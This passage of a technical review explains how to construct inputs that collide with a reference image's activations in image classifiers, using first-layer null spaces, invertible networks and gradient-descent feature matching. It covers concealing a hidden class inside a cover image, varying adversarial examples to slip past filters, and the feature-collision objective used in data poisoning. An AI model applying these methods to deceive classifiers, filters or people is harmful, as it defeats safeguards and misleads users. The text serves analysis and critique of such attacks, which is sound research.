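One can add the null vector that brings the reference example r as close as possible to a look-alike image s, rather than an arbitrary pattern. Let P be the matrix that projects each patch onto the null space. For each patch, P = V₂V₂ᵀ, where the columns of V₂ are the basis vectors from step 2. Any image v splits into Pv, which has no effect on the first layer's output, and v − Pv, which determines that output.

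Every image with the same first-layer output as r has the form r + n, where n is in the null space. By Pythagoras' theorem, its squared distance from s is

‖r + n − s‖² = ‖(r − s) − P(r − s)‖² + ‖P(r − s) + n‖².

The first term does not depend on n. The second is zero when n = P(s − r), so the closest colliding image is

x* = r + P(s − r) = (r − Pr) + Ps.

The constructed input keeps the part of the reference example that determines the output and takes the rest from the look-alike. Its distance from the look-alike is the length of the part of r − s that lies outside the null space.

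For example, the null space of the matrix with rows (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) consists of the multiples of (1, 1, −1). Let r = (1, 2, 3), which the matrix maps to (4, 5), and s = (5, 1, 0). The difference s − r is (4, −1, −3), and its projection onto the null direction is (2, 2, −2). Adding this projection to r gives x* = (3, 4, 1), which the matrix also maps to (4, 5). The distance to s is √26, about 5.1, from r and √14, about 3.7, from x*.

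No image with the same first-layer output as r can be closer to s. An image that collides with r only at a later layer might be closer, but this method cannot find it.

### Why 75% of the dimensions may carry little of the picture

In DeiT-Tiny, the look-alike determines x* in three quarters of its dimensions. If r and s were both random static, their difference would be spread evenly over all directions, so about a quarter of the squared distance, or half the distance, would remain.

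Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, so most of the difference between two photographs consists of broad areas of light, dark and colour. A first layer can preserve nearly all of that difference with a quarter of the dimensions. Suppose DeiT-Tiny's first layer averaged each 2 × 2 block of pixels in each colour. Each patch would then give 8 × 8 × 3 = 192 numbers, as many as the real layer has units, and the null space would again have 576 dimensions. But the numbers from all the patches would form a copy of the picture at 112 × 112 pixels instead of 224 × 224, and people can recognise most photographs at that size. The look-alike would determine only the differences between pixels within each block, so x* would look like the reference example with some fine texture added.

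DeiT-Tiny's trained weights do not compute this particular average, so how much of a photograph its null space holds has to be measured. The quantity to compute is

‖P(s − r)‖² / ‖s − r‖²,

the share of the squared difference that the search can remove. If it is 0.95, the remaining distance is about 22% of the original. If it is 0.05, the remaining distance is about 97%, and x* is hardly any closer to the look-alike than the reference example was. Even this ratio measures pixel distance rather than what people see, so someone still has to look at the result.

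### What the pixel range rules out

The formula for x* can give values that no image can have. Suppose the numbers in the small example must lie between 0 and 5, and the look-alike is s = (5, 5, 0). The formula gives approximately (4.33, 5.33, −0.33). Clipping this to the allowed range gives (4.33, 5, 0), which the matrix maps to (4.33, 5) instead of (4, 5), so the collision is lost. The closest input within the range that still collides is (4, 5, 0), which is at a distance of 1 from the look-alike, compared with about 0.82 for the formula's answer.

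For a whole patch, one has to solve

minimise ‖x − s‖² subject to Wx = Wr and every pixel of x within its range.

This is a convex quadratic program, which existing software can solve reliably. The reference patch satisfies both conditions, so a solution always exists, and it is unique. In DeiT-Tiny, the problem separates into 196 independent problems with 768 unknowns each. Each solution is the look-alike patch plus a weighted sum of the layer's 192 filters, clipped to the allowed range. The weights are chosen so that the clipped patch has the right output.

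In some patches, the range of allowed pixel values leaves no freedom. In the example with averaged blocks, a black block has an average of 0, so all four pixels must stay black because none can be negative. White blocks are also fixed, because no pixel can exceed the maximum. A mid-grey block can become any mixture of light and dark pixels with the same average. A reference example with moderate brightness and contrast therefore leaves more room for the look-alike than one with deep shadows and bright highlights.

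The range also limits the simpler search with one null vector. β can grow only until some pixel reaches the edge of its range. If a pixel is already white and φ would brighten it, no positive β is possible. Giving each patch its own scale helps, because such a pixel then limits only its own patch.

### What Ozbulak and colleagues showed

Ozbulak and colleagues demonstrate the search on three networks. For ResNet-50, they add a repeated basis vector to a photograph and report exactly the same output. For ViT-Base, they show several differently distorted versions of an image that share the same top five predictions. The third network, MobileNet-V3, divides an image into labelled regions, which stay the same after the change.

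The ViT-Base result is the most reliable because that network's patches do not overlap. However, the search has far fewer dimensions to work with than in DeiT-Tiny. With the reported nullity of 13, it can move an image in 13 × 196 = 2,548 dimensions, or 1.7% of the total, and some of those directions may be only approximately null. For the two convolutional networks, overlapping patches make it uncertain whether the finished images collide exactly.

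They then measured the changes in 100 images with two similarity scores. Peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR, depends only on pixel values:

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(M² / MSE),

where M is the largest possible pixel value and MSE is the mean squared difference between the images. Doubling β quadruples the mean squared difference and lowers PSNR by about 6 decibels. The other score, LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), compares the activations that two images produce in a trained network, and a score of 0 means that it finds no difference. As β rose, PSNR fell, but LPIPS registered no change. Ozbulak and colleagues conclude that relying only on neural networks to compare images is risky.

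That conclusion depends on which network computes LPIPS. If it is the same network that supplied the null vectors, a score of 0 follows from the collision. A different network would normally give a nonzero score. The standard versions of LPIPS use AlexNet, VGG-16 or SqueezeNet, and by Ozbulak and colleagues' count, the first layers of VGG-16 and SqueezeNet have no null directions. The article does not name the network behind its LPIPS scores. The experiment therefore shows that an attacker who knows the network behind a similarity score can defeat that score, not that LPIPS is weak in general.

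Ozbulak and colleagues also added null vectors to adversarial examples, and the wrong predictions stayed the same. They made the adversarial examples with existing methods, including projected gradient descent, which builds up a small harmful change over many steps. The printed formula for this combination adds the adversarial image twice. The intended formula is x̂ = x′ + βφ, where x′ is the adversarial image.

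Attackers usually keep every pixel within a fixed distance of the original so that people do not notice the change. The attack and the null pattern together have to stay within this limit. One way to ensure this is to split the limit between them, for example by letting the attack change each pixel by up to 6 brightness levels and the null pattern by up to 2 when the limit is 8.

According to Ozbulak and colleagues, the existence of countless colliding adversarial examples makes the risk worse than previously thought. But the added pattern causes no new misclassification, because it leaves the first layer's output unchanged. The attacker still has to find the first adversarial example by other means. The null space then provides many variants of that example, which could help the attacker evade a filter that looks for known adversarial images pixel by pixel.

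Colliding images can also mislead people who try to explain a prediction. Grad-CAM highlights the image regions behind a prediction, using a layer's activations and the gradients with respect to them. In their supplement, Ozbulak and colleagues show that a photograph and its unrecognisable partner give the same Grad-CAM maps at ResNet-50's four main stages, but different maps at the first convolutional layer. This difference is unexpected, because if the first layer's outputs are equal, its activations and gradients are too. The maps would differ if the software had used the layer's input, or if the finished images did not collide exactly.

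The article also predicts identical maps from Score-CAM, another method of this kind, but this doesn't follow. Score-CAM multiplies the image by a mask and runs the result through the network again, and a null pattern generally stops being null when a mask weakens some of its pixels more than others.

### Rounding errors

In the 2022 preprint, Ozbulak and colleagues wrote that rounding leaves a residue in Wφ of up to 10⁻⁷ in single precision and 10⁻¹⁵ in double precision. They warned that later layers might enlarge it, so that two outputs that should be identical would only be similar. But the 2026 article reports residues of at most about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ throughout ResNet-50 and states that they have no impact on the results.

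The later measurement only partly addresses the earlier warning. Residues as small as 10⁻¹⁴ require double precision, but people usually run classifiers in single precision or lower. The measurement also used basis vectors alone, without a photograph. The residue grows in proportion to β, so at β = 2,048 a single-precision residue of 10⁻⁷ becomes about 2 × 10⁻⁴.

The values for the later stages are also hard to interpret. The standard ResNet-50 has normalisation layers that add constants, so even an all-zero input produces activations well above 10⁻¹⁴. The reported values must either be differences from those activations or come from a version of the network without the constants.

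Still, errors of this size rarely change the predicted class. A difference of 10⁻⁴ in each logit cannot reverse the order of the two largest if they are a full unit apart, but it could if they are almost tied. The article's statement is therefore reasonable for most predictions, but the preprint's warning applies to any claim that the outputs are identical.

Repeating the whole calculation in double precision, including the basis, shows whether rounding caused the difference between the logits. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful* does this for its chest X-ray classifier. If the difference shrinks from about 10⁻⁴ to about 10⁻¹², rounding caused it. If it hardly changes, the direction was not null. This check applies to the image in memory, because saving it as an ordinary 8-bit file introduces much larger rounding errors.

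### Hidden images

The clearest examples of a first-layer collision between two recognisable images come from small networks that classify handwritten digits. *Null Space Properties of Neural Networks with Applications to Image Steganography* (Li and Short, 2024) uses null spaces to make pictures that look like one digit to a person but that a network classifies as another. Steganography means concealing a message inside something innocent, and here the message is the class of a hidden image.

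Their network takes 28 × 28 pixel images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. It has hidden layers of 32 and 16 units and an output layer of 10. The first layer reduces 784 pixel values to 32 numbers, so its null space has 752 dimensions, or 96% of the total.

Li and Short combine a hidden image H with a cover image C:

S = α₁(H − PH) + α₂PC.

The result S is the closest colliding image from the derivation above, with α₁H as the reference example and α₂C as the look-alike. The factors α₁ and α₂, both between 0 and 1, reduce the contrast of the two images so that their sum fits within the allowed pixel range, here −1 to 1. In the published version of the paper, Li and Short (2025) give pseudocode that sets α₁ to 0.2, then chooses the largest α₂ that keeps every pixel within the range. They also calculated the largest α₁ that keeps the hidden part alone within the range.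 Over 60,000 training images, this limit averaged 0.71 and never fell below 0.40, so a value of 0.2 kept the hidden part within the range for all of them.

S has the same logits as the faded image 0.2H, but the logits of H itself may differ. Li and Short therefore trained the network on both full-strength and faded digits. It correctly classified 99.79% of the full-strength training images and 99.78% of the faded ones. They took their hidden images from a set of 50,000 that the network classified correctly in both forms.

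In one example, the cover is a 7 and the hidden image is a 2. The combined picture looks like a 7 with some noise, but the network classifies it as a 2 with 99.9% confidence. Another looks like a 3, and the network classifies it as a 5 with the same confidence. Li and Short report that the hidden digits are barely visible.

In an example from Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing pictures, a picture that looks like trousers hides a faded shirt. The network classifies it as a shirt with 86.4% confidence, compared with nearly 100% for the original shirt. The faded shirt on its own also gives 86.4%, as an exact collision requires, so the loss of confidence came from the fading and the cover had no effect. Fading had made the buttons and collar hard to see, and the network gave a 13.4% probability to "T-shirt/top".

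Li and Short also applied the method to handwritten letters and to CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The null-space parts of digits and letters kept most of their appearance, while those of the photographs could look noisier. In the published version, they suggest training networks with larger null spaces to solve this. That works for someone who wants to hide images, but they have to design the network for that purpose. Li and Short also note that convolutional networks usually have a much smaller null space, or none.

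In *What Your Model Threw Away and Why You'll Want It Back*, Bradshaw (2026) compares the trained network in Li and Short's method to a decryption key, since running it on the picture reveals the hidden class. Changes in the null space of a ReLU network's first weight matrix preserve the output for every input, but an individual input usually allows other changes too. Bradshaw's claim that this null space contains every change that preserves the output at a given input is therefore too strong. Li and Short's network has 10 logits, so small changes in at least 784 − 10 = 774 dimensions around a typical image leave the logits unchanged. The first layer's null space accounts for 752 of those dimensions.

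### Noise over a photograph is not another photograph

Li and Short's results do not extend easily to classifiers for photographs. Their network's first layer passes on 32 numbers per image, while DeiT-Tiny's passes on 37,632. A colliding image for DeiT-Tiny has to reproduce all 37,632, and the example with averaged blocks shows that this many numbers can contain a recognisable copy of the reference example.

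The Null-space search most readily produces the reference example covered in patterned noise. When β is small, a person can still recognise the original object, and the classifier's prediction should stay the same. When β is large, the noise hides the object. Ozbulak and colleagues regard a confident prediction for such an unrecognisable image as a fault. The prediction does show that the network ignores a very large change, but not that it confuses two kinds of object, because people would not give the noisy image another label.

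A photograph of a dog collides with a photograph of a lorry in this way only if their difference lies in the null space. In DeiT-Tiny, the difference must satisfy 37,632 equations, which practically never happens with two independently taken photographs. The closest colliding image x* is the lorry photograph altered to satisfy them, and the alterations may be large enough to make it look like the dog again. Ozbulak and colleagues do not use a look-alike image in their demonstrations, so they do not show how convincing x* would be for a network such as DeiT-Tiny.

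Null directions in later layers can correspond to more recognisable changes. *SING* (2026) examines the last layer of image classifiers by removing the null part of an image's features and comparing the result with the original in a model that links images to text. It finds that the null part can carry colours, textures and backgrounds. But a null vector of a later layer gives a collision only if some image produces the altered features. Ozbulak and colleagues point out that one exists if the original features lie in the interior of the set that the earlier layers can produce, because adding a small enough multiple of the null vector then keeps the features in that set. A small multiple may not change the picture much, though, and finding the image requires solving a system of non-linear equations unless the network can run backwards.

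## Building an exact collision by running an invertible network backwards

A collision at the logits leaves much more freedom than one at the first layer, because only 1,000 numbers have to match. Jacobsen and colleagues made such collisions easy to compute by building a classifier that can run backwards. They could choose the logits first and then compute an image that produces them.

### A block that can run backwards

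Their network consists of coupling blocks, in a form that goes back to *NICE* (2014). A coupling block splits its input into two halves, a and b, and computes

(a, b) → (b, a + f(b)).

To run the block backwards on an output (u, v), one computes

(u, v) → (v − f(u), u).

The block's inverse evaluates f but does not invert it, so f can contain convolutions and ReLUs that lose information without the block as a whole losing any.

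If f(b) = 2 × ReLU(b − 1), then f(3) = 4, so the input (2, 3) gives the output (3, 6). The first output is the second input, 3, and subtracting f(3) from the second output recovers the first input, 6 − 4 = 2. The inputs (5, 0) and (5, 1) have different outputs, (0, 5) and (1, 5), even though f is 0 for both.

A single block copies one half of its input unchanged, so the halves swap places before the next block. According to *NICE*, at least three blocks are needed for all the numbers to influence one another, and the inverse takes no more computation than the forward pass.

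### A classifier that discards nothing until the end

*i-RevNet* (Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon, 2018) showed that a network made of such blocks can classify ImageNet photographs. Most classifiers shrink the image by pooling neighbouring values or skipping positions, which discards numbers. The i-RevNet instead moves each 2 × 2 block of pixels into extra channels, turning 3 channels of 224 × 224 values into 12 channels of 112 × 112. After 100 coupling blocks and several such rearrangements, the image has become 3,072 channels of 7 × 7 values, which is still 150,528 numbers. The network reduces these only at the end, when it averages each channel, applies a ReLU and multiplies by a matrix to get 1,000 logits.

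This version's first guess was wrong for 26.7% of the validation images (its top-1 error), compared with 24.7% for ResNet-50, which has a similar number of parameters. A second i-RevNet matched ResNet-50's error exactly, but it had about six times as many parameters and added zeros to the input image, which doubled the number of values in every layer.

Because the network pads its input with zeros, it produces 301,056 final numbers from only 150,528 pixel values, so most lists of final numbers do not come from any image. The network can recover an image from its unedited final numbers, but edited numbers usually don't correspond to any image. Building collisions this way requires a bijective network, in which every possible list of final numbers comes from exactly one input.

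Jacobsen and colleagues modified the bijective design so that the logits are simply the first 1,000 of the final numbers. They call the result a fully invertible RevNet and write its output as

F(x) = (z_s, z_n),

where z_s contains the logits, or "semantic" variables, and z_n contains the other 149,528 numbers, the "nuisance" variables. The prediction depends only on z_s. The network's top-1 error was 29.5%, so it is a working ImageNet classifier, though 4.8 percentage points worse than ResNet-50.

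### Swapping the nuisance variables

The construction is called metameric sampling, after metamers, which are physically different colours that look identical to the eye. Given a reference example r and a look-alike image s:

1. Run r through the network and keep its logits, z_s(r).
2. Run s through the network and keep its nuisance variables, z_n(s).
3. Join them into one list, (z_s(r), z_n(s)).
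4. Run the network backwards on this list to get x* = F⁻¹(z_s(r), z_n(s)).
5. Run x* forwards and compare its logits with those of r.

The logits match because F undoes F⁻¹. Running x* forwards gives back the list from step 3, which begins with the logits of r. The procedure requires no search and works for any pair of images.

In the small example, we treat the first output as the nuisance variable and the second as the logit. The reference example (2, 3) has logit 6 and nuisance variable 3. The look-alike (7, 1) has logit 7 and nuisance variable 1. Combining the reference's logit with the look-alike's nuisance variable gives the output (1, 6), which the inverse block maps to x* = (6, 1). The logit of x* is 6 + f(1) = 6, the same as the reference's. x* is a distance of 1 from the look-alike and about 4.5 from the reference example.

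The collision happens only at the logits. All the layers before the final split are injective, so x* and r have different activations in each of them. The paper's abstract describes changing an image's content "without changing the hidden activations", which for this network can only refer to the logits.

### Why the result looks like the second image

Of all the images with r's logits, x* has the final numbers closest to those of s, since the two lists differ only in the logits. But the inverse can turn a modest change in the final numbers into a large change in the pixels. With the reference example (9, 8), the logit is 23, and the same look-alike gives x* = (23, 1), which is 16 units away from (7, 1). If inputs had to lie between 0 and 10, x* would not be a valid input.

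Training explains the resemblance better than the nuisance variables' 99.3% share of the final numbers does, because a large share of the dimensions can hold little of the picture, as the example with averaged blocks showed. The network is trained to produce logits that identify the class, but training does nothing to remove the same information from the nuisance variables. The nuisance variables of a dog photograph can therefore still describe a complete dog, and the inverse network reproduces it whatever the logits are.

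Classification also needs only a small part of what the network computes. Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon averaged the i-RevNet's final values over the image and kept only the directions in which they varied most. The accuracy of simple classifiers on 100 ImageNet classes fell significantly only with 200 directions or fewer.

The nuisance variables have to come from a real image for the result to look like one. In *Inverting Neural Networks*, Pattichis, Janampa and colleagues (2026) start from a desired classification and invert a network layer by layer. The images they produce look random but get near-perfect classification scores.

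### Why an exact method is still a heuristic

Jacobsen and colleagues call metameric sampling a heuristic because x* may not be a natural image, even though its logits are certain to match. In real photographs, the logits and the nuisance variables may depend on each other. For example, nuisance variables that describe a dog in detail may never occur with the logits of a fish. Swapping the logits would then give the inverse network a combination that no photograph produces, and the output could be anything. Every swapped list would be as plausible as one from a photograph only if the logits and nuisance variables were independent across real images, and ordinary training does not make them independent.

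The construction also does not keep x* within the permitted pixel range, and clipping x* to that range changes the logits. The convex program for null-space collisions does not apply here because the condition on the logits is non-linear.

### Two spheres

Jacobsen and colleagues first tested the method on a task where the correct answer is known for every example. Each input is a point in 100 dimensions on one of two concentric spheres, with radii 1 and 10, and the network has to identify which sphere the point is on.

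They took a data point and one of its metameric samples and plotted the network's decisions across the plane that the two define. A path in this plane leads from one sphere to the other without changing the decision. A second classifier, trained on the nuisance variables alone, did not make this mistake. The variables that the first classifier discards therefore contained information about the radius that its logits lacked.

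Training is not the only cause, however. Any bijective network that assigns two logits and 98 nuisance variables to these points must have exact collisions between the spheres:

1. Take any point on the inner sphere, hold its logits fixed and let the nuisance variables take every possible value. Run backwards, the network turns these lists into a connected surface of inputs that all have the same logits.
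2. This surface cannot stay inside the outer sphere. The network is continuous, so inputs from a bounded region give bounded final numbers, but the nuisance variables on the surface grow without limit.
3. Since the surface begins inside the outer sphere and continues beyond it, it must cross that sphere somewhere. The crossing point has the same logits as the point on the inner sphere, but belongs to the other class.

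Every point on the inner sphere therefore collides with at least one on the outer sphere, and the classifier must be wrong about one of them. Such errors can be so rare that testing on random points never finds any. The argument also applies to the classifier that uses only the nuisance variables, if one holds those fixed and varies the logits instead. Finding no collisions in one plane does not mean that this classifier has none.

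The argument proves less for images, because pixel values must stay within a fixed range. The surface of images with the same logits might leave that range before it reaches a recognisable picture of anything else, so experiments are needed to check whether it reaches one.

### Digits and photographs

Jacobsen and colleagues ran the swap on MNIST digits and ImageNet photographs. They display the results in columns of three images. The top image supplied the logits, the bottom one supplied the nuisance variables, and the middle one is the constructed image. It has the same logits (10 for MNIST, 1,000 for ImageNet) as the top image but completely different content.

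The fully invertible RevNet has no null space in any layer before the final split, so these collisions, unlike Li and Short's hidden digits, do not depend on a null space in the first layer.

The evidence that the images look natural is weaker. Jacobsen and colleagues judged this by eye. They write that the class-specific content of "almost any image" can be changed in this way, but they did not measure a success rate by having a group of people label the images. Such a measurement would be useful because the people in Feather and colleagues' experiments could barely classify images matched at the late stages of ordinary networks.

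### Rounding in both directions

The i-RevNet's inverse is accurate for ordinary images. Running the ImageNet validation images forwards and then backwards through the network gave an average relative error of about 3 × 10⁻⁶, compared with 5 × 10⁻⁶ for images of random noise. Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon describe both errors as close to the limit of the computer's precision.

They also found that the inverse is very sensitive in many directions. For a typical photograph, they measured how strongly the network stretches small changes to the image in 150,528 perpendicular directions. The 1,000 directions it stretches most account for 80% of the total squared stretching, and the top 10,000 account for 97%. Small changes to the image in most directions therefore hardly affect the final numbers, so running the network backwards can turn small changes in those numbers into large changes in the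 image.

*Understanding and Mitigating Exploding Inverses in Invertible Neural Networks* (Behrmann, Vicol and colleagues, 2020) shows that networks with an exact mathematical inverse can fail to invert on a computer. This matters for metameric sampling because it runs the inverse on a list that did not come from an image. The risk is greater with affine coupling blocks, which multiply one half of the input as well as adding to it. In one of the paper's examples, each block multiplies a number by 0.1 and adds 0.123456789. After ten blocks, the outputs for inputs 1 and 2 differ by only 10⁻¹⁰, so a computer using single precision stores the same number for both.

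Similar failures occurred in Glow, an affine network for generating images, after it was trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. Running it forwards and backwards worked on CIFAR-10 images, but gave infinite errors for 38.9% of images from another photograph collection and for all images of random noise. Additive blocks, which the i-RevNet uses, are more stable because their stretching has a fixed upper limit in both directions. Even so, the only way to confirm that a particular collision survived the rounding is the last step of the procedure, running x* forwards.

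### Classifiers that cannot run backwards

Few people use invertible networks to classify images. *Adversarial Examples* (2019), a set of notes on the paper, raises this as its main criticism and expresses doubt that the results apply much to standard convolutional networks. Jacobsen and colleagues address this by using gradient descent to match the logits of ResNet-152, an ordinary classifier, and get similar-looking results.

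That experiment shows that the effect isn't limited to invertible networks. But the match is only approximate, and the constructed image may be an ordinary adversarial example of s. The experiment doesn't show whether ResNet-152 has exact collisions between natural-looking images of different classes, or how common they would be.

Rewriting an ordinary classifier in invertible form might allow the exact method to transfer. In *A Nonlinear Singular Value Theory for Neural Networks*, Brown, Muñoz and colleagues (2026) prove that most common architectures are equivalent to an injective map followed by a linear layer, if the inputs are bounded and the output at one chosen input is subtracted first. For a classifier with 150,528 inputs and 1,000 logits, the injective map produces 151,528 numbers, and the linear layer discards 150,528 of them.

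Swapping those ignored numbers between two images usually produces a list that corresponds to no image, because the list has more numbers than an image has pixel values, as in the padded i-RevNet. Brown and colleagues propose finding the closest list that does correspond to an image, but moving to it can change the logits, in which case the collision is only approximate.

### Later uses of the same steps

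Researchers have since edited and inverted image encodings for other purposes. *ECINN* (2021) uses this approach to change an invertible classifier's prediction. It shifts an image's encoding along the line between the average encodings of two classes, either just to the decision boundary or well past it, then inverts the result to show what would have to change in the picture. Unlike metameric sampling, which keeps the class variables and replaces the rest, ECINN changes the class and tries to preserve everything else about the image.

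Rombach, Esser and Ommer (2020), in *Making Sense of CNNs*, study ordinary classifiers by training a separate invertible network afterwards. They first train an autoencoder, which consists of an encoder that compresses images and a decoder that reconstructs them. The invertible network then separates the compressed image into what the classifier's features contain and what they leave out. Drawing new random values for the second part gives different images that should have about the same features. Rombach and colleagues sample only images that are likely under the training data, which deals with the problem of unnatural combinations. However, because a learned decoder produces the images, their features are not guaranteed to match exactly.

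The closest successor is Ehrlich, Arad and colleagues (2026), in *Surjective Pseudo-Invertible Neural Networks*. Their coupling blocks discard one part of the input, x₁, and output

y = x₀ · s(x₁) + t(x₁),

where s is always positive. For any desired output y and any choice of x₁, exactly one x₀ satisfies the equation. To give an image a new output, they change y and, in a single block, leave x₁ as it was. This is the same operation as joining one image's logits to another's nuisance variables.

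Ehrlich and colleagues use it to steer a diffusion model, which generates an image by removing noise in many steps, towards the 1,000 logits of a given ImageNet photograph. They want the images to show the photograph's class, so they count a mismatch between logits and content as a failure. The images also match the target logits only approximately. In a similar experiment with faces, the images agreed with the target on 92.5% of 40 attributes according to the network that guided them, and on 87.9% according to an independent classifier. They add that when their network stands in for an existing classifier, its guarantees apply only to the stand-in.

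## Copying another example's features by gradient descent

Most image classifiers cannot be inverted, and the null space of the first layer, if it has one, most readily gives patterned noise rather than a second recognisable picture. Researchers therefore usually have to search for collisions. They record the reference example's activations at some layer, then use gradient descent to adjust the pixels of another image until its activations are close to the recorded ones. This works at almost any layer of almost any network, but the collisions are approximate.

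### The objective and the update

Let φ(x) be the activations of the image x at the chosen layer, and let r be the reference example. The search minimises the loss

L(x) = ½‖φ(x) − φ(r)‖²

by repeating the update

x ← x − ηJᵀ(φ(x) − φ(r)).

Here η is the step size and J is the Jacobian, a matrix that gives the effect of a small change in each pixel on each activation. The residual, φ(x) − φ(r), is the remaining mismatch. Multiplying it by Jᵀ converts it into a change in the pixels. The network's weights stay fixed.

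In a linear layer, J is the weight matrix itself, so the search is easy to follow by hand. Take the matrix with rows (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) again, with the reference example (1, 2, 3), whose activations are (4, 5). Starting from the image (5, 1, 0) with η = 0.5, the search goes as follows:

| Step | Image | Activations | Distance from (4, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (5, 1, 0) | (5, 1) | 4.12 |
| 1 | (4.5, 3, 1.5) | (6, 4.5) | 2.06 |
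| 2 | (3.5, 3.25, 0.75) | (4.25, 4) | 1.03 |
| 3 | (3.375, 3.75, 1.125) | (4.5, 4.875) | 0.52 |

The distance halves at every step. After ten steps it is about 0.004, but it never reaches zero. The image approaches (3, 4, 1), the same image that the null-space formula gave as the colliding image closest to (5, 1, 0). The two methods agree because every update is a weighted sum of the matrix's rows. Those rows are perpendicular to the null space, so the search never changes the null part of the starting image.

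In a deep network, J changes as the image changes, so the search may not end at the closest collision. It still mainly changes the aspects of the image that the layer responds to and leaves the rest as it was. The resulting collision therefore tends to look like the starting image, whether that was a photograph or noise.

### Staying close to a photograph

Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, started from a look-alike image s and added a hard limit on the change:

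minimise ‖φ(x) − φ(r)‖² subject to |xᵢ − sᵢ| < δ for every pixel value i.

They usually set δ to 10 on a scale of 0 to 255, a change people hardly notice. They solved the problem with L-BFGS-B, a standard algorithm that estimates the curvature of the loss from past gradients and keeps each variable within given bounds.

The main test used 100 random pairs of photographs and matched the 4,096 activations in the last hidden layer of CaffeNet, an ImageNet classifier similar to AlexNet. The network never gave the constructed image the class of the photograph it resembled. In 95% of cases it gave the class of the reference example, although the objective did not include classes. On other networks and training sets, the figure was 97% to 100%.

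Distances between features are better evidence of a collision than the class the network assigns. In a larger test of more than 20,000 pairs, the constructed image was often the reference example's nearest neighbour in feature space, and it was much closer to the reference than other images of that class usually are to their own nearest neighbours. Its features had also moved well away from the look-alike's. With δ = 10, only 8% of constructed images were closer to their look-alike in feature space than two images of the look-alike's class are to each other on average.

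### How the layer and the limit affect the match

Deeper layers are easier to match. The table gives the average distance left between the constructed image and the reference example, as a fraction of the look-alike's original distance from the reference example. Sabour and colleagues measured this fraction on both the trained network and a copy with random weights.

| Layer and weights | δ = 5 | δ = 10 | δ = 15 | δ = 20 | δ = 25 |
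|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second convolution, trained | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Second convolution, random | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Last hidden layer, trained | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Last hidden layer, random | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.04 |

At the second convolution, nearly half the distance remains even with the loosest limit, so those images are not collisions in any useful sense. The number of activations does not fully explain the poor match. The layer has 186,624 activations, more than the 154,587 pixel values in the input, but a later stage with only 43,264 activations left almost the same fractions of the distance.

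The random network has learned nothing about dogs or lorries, yet at δ = 25 its last hidden layer matches as well as the trained network's. Sabour and colleagues conclude that the effect may come from the architecture. A close match between the features of two photographs is therefore not by itself evidence that the network learned in training to confuse the two kinds of object.

They also tested whether one linear approximation would be enough. They computed J once, at the look-alike image, and minimised the loss as if J were constant. The resulting images kept at least 80% of the original distance, so the search has to recompute the gradient as it goes.

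The matches are specific to the weights of the network they were made for. When Sabour and colleagues tested images made for one network on other networks, those networks misclassified 54% of them on average, but usually not as the reference example's class.

### Distance measures and extra terms

A penalty can replace the hard limit, as in the poisoning objective of Shafahi and colleagues, which adds β‖x − s‖² to the loss. The penalty keeps x closer to s but makes the feature match less exact. Suppose a single activation equals the pixel value x, which is 4 in the reference example and 0 in the look-alike s. The loss (x − 4)² + βx² is smallest at x = 4/(1 + β), so with β = 0.1 the search stops at about 3.64 instead of 4. A hard limit of 5 would allow an exact match, while a limit of 3 would stop the search at 3.

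Terms that favour natural-looking images have the same drawback. Feather and colleagues tried a smoothness term that penalises differences between neighbouring pixels, together with a term that penalises pixel values far from the average. People recognised the resulting images more often, but the activations tended to match less well. With the strongest smoothness term, only 2 of 400 images made for the first ReLU layer of AlexNet passed the checks for a successful match.

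The measure of distance also affects what counts as a match. Squared distance depends on the scale of the activations, so Feather and colleagues divide the size of the residual by the size of the reference example's activations. Correlation doesn't depend on scale, but it can be high despite a large mismatch. The activations (1, 2, 3) and (2, 4, 6) have a correlation of exactly 1, although one list is double the other. Their cosine similarity, which compares only the directions of the two lists, is also 1. The signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the size of the activations with the size of the residual, is 0 decibels for this pair and 40 decibels for a residual of 1%. It therefore helps to combine measures, and Feather and colleagues used two kinds of correlation and the signal-to-noise ratio.

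### Matching logits and embeddings

To match the logits of ResNet-152, Jacobsen and colleagues minimised the mean squared difference over all 1,000 logits and put no limit on the change to the image. Each search took 3,000 steps with Adam at a learning rate of 0.01. Adam is a version of gradient descent that adjusts the step size separately for each pixel.

Adam usually changes a pixel by no more than about the learning rate at each step, so 3,000 steps could in principle change one by up to 30 units, while pixel values rescaled for a classifier like this one span only about 5. The procedure therefore does not force the final image to resemble the starting image, and the resemblance is an experimental result. Jacobsen and colleagues show the images but do not report how much the logits still differ, so the quality of the matches is unknown.

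The same search works on vision transformers. Salman, Shams and Liu (2024), in *Intriguing Equivalence Structures of the Embedding Space of Vision Transformers*, used it to match embeddings, the lists of numbers that a general-purpose model passes on to other software. Their main model was ImageBind, which represents images, text and other kinds of data in one shared space and turns an image of 150,528 values into an embedding of 1,024.

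They also set no limit on how much the photographs could change, but the finished images looked the same as the originals. The search took about 25,000 steps with a learning rate of 0.001 and about 3,000 with 0.09. ImageBind classified altered photographs of cats as a dog, a tiger, a racing car, a panda and a zebra, depending on which embedding each one copied. Searches that started from random noise also reached the chosen embedding, and the procedure worked on five other families of vision transformer.

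To explain why such small changes are enough, Salman and colleagues also measured how fast the embedding changes in different directions. It changed about 100 times faster along the directions the search took than along random ones, and about 10,000 times faster than along directions in the null space of J, which has at least 150,528 − 1,024 = 149,504 dimensions. However, J describes only small changes around one image, so a long step in the null space can still alter the embedding.

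Two images with the same embedding get the same result from every classifier that uses only the embedding, so a collision in the embedding can affect more classifiers than a collision in one classifier's logits. Salman and colleagues describe very different images as sharing a representation, but their searches find embeddings that only nearly match. They report success on every image they tried and show examples, but they give no table of the remaining distances between embeddings.

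### Starting from noise: model metamers

Feather and colleagues use the search to compare networks with people. They call the constructed inputs model metamers. They reason that if a network ignores the same differences as people, then people should be able to recognise a metamer as the same kind of thing as the original. They start from random noise so that the starting image does not favour any kind of object.

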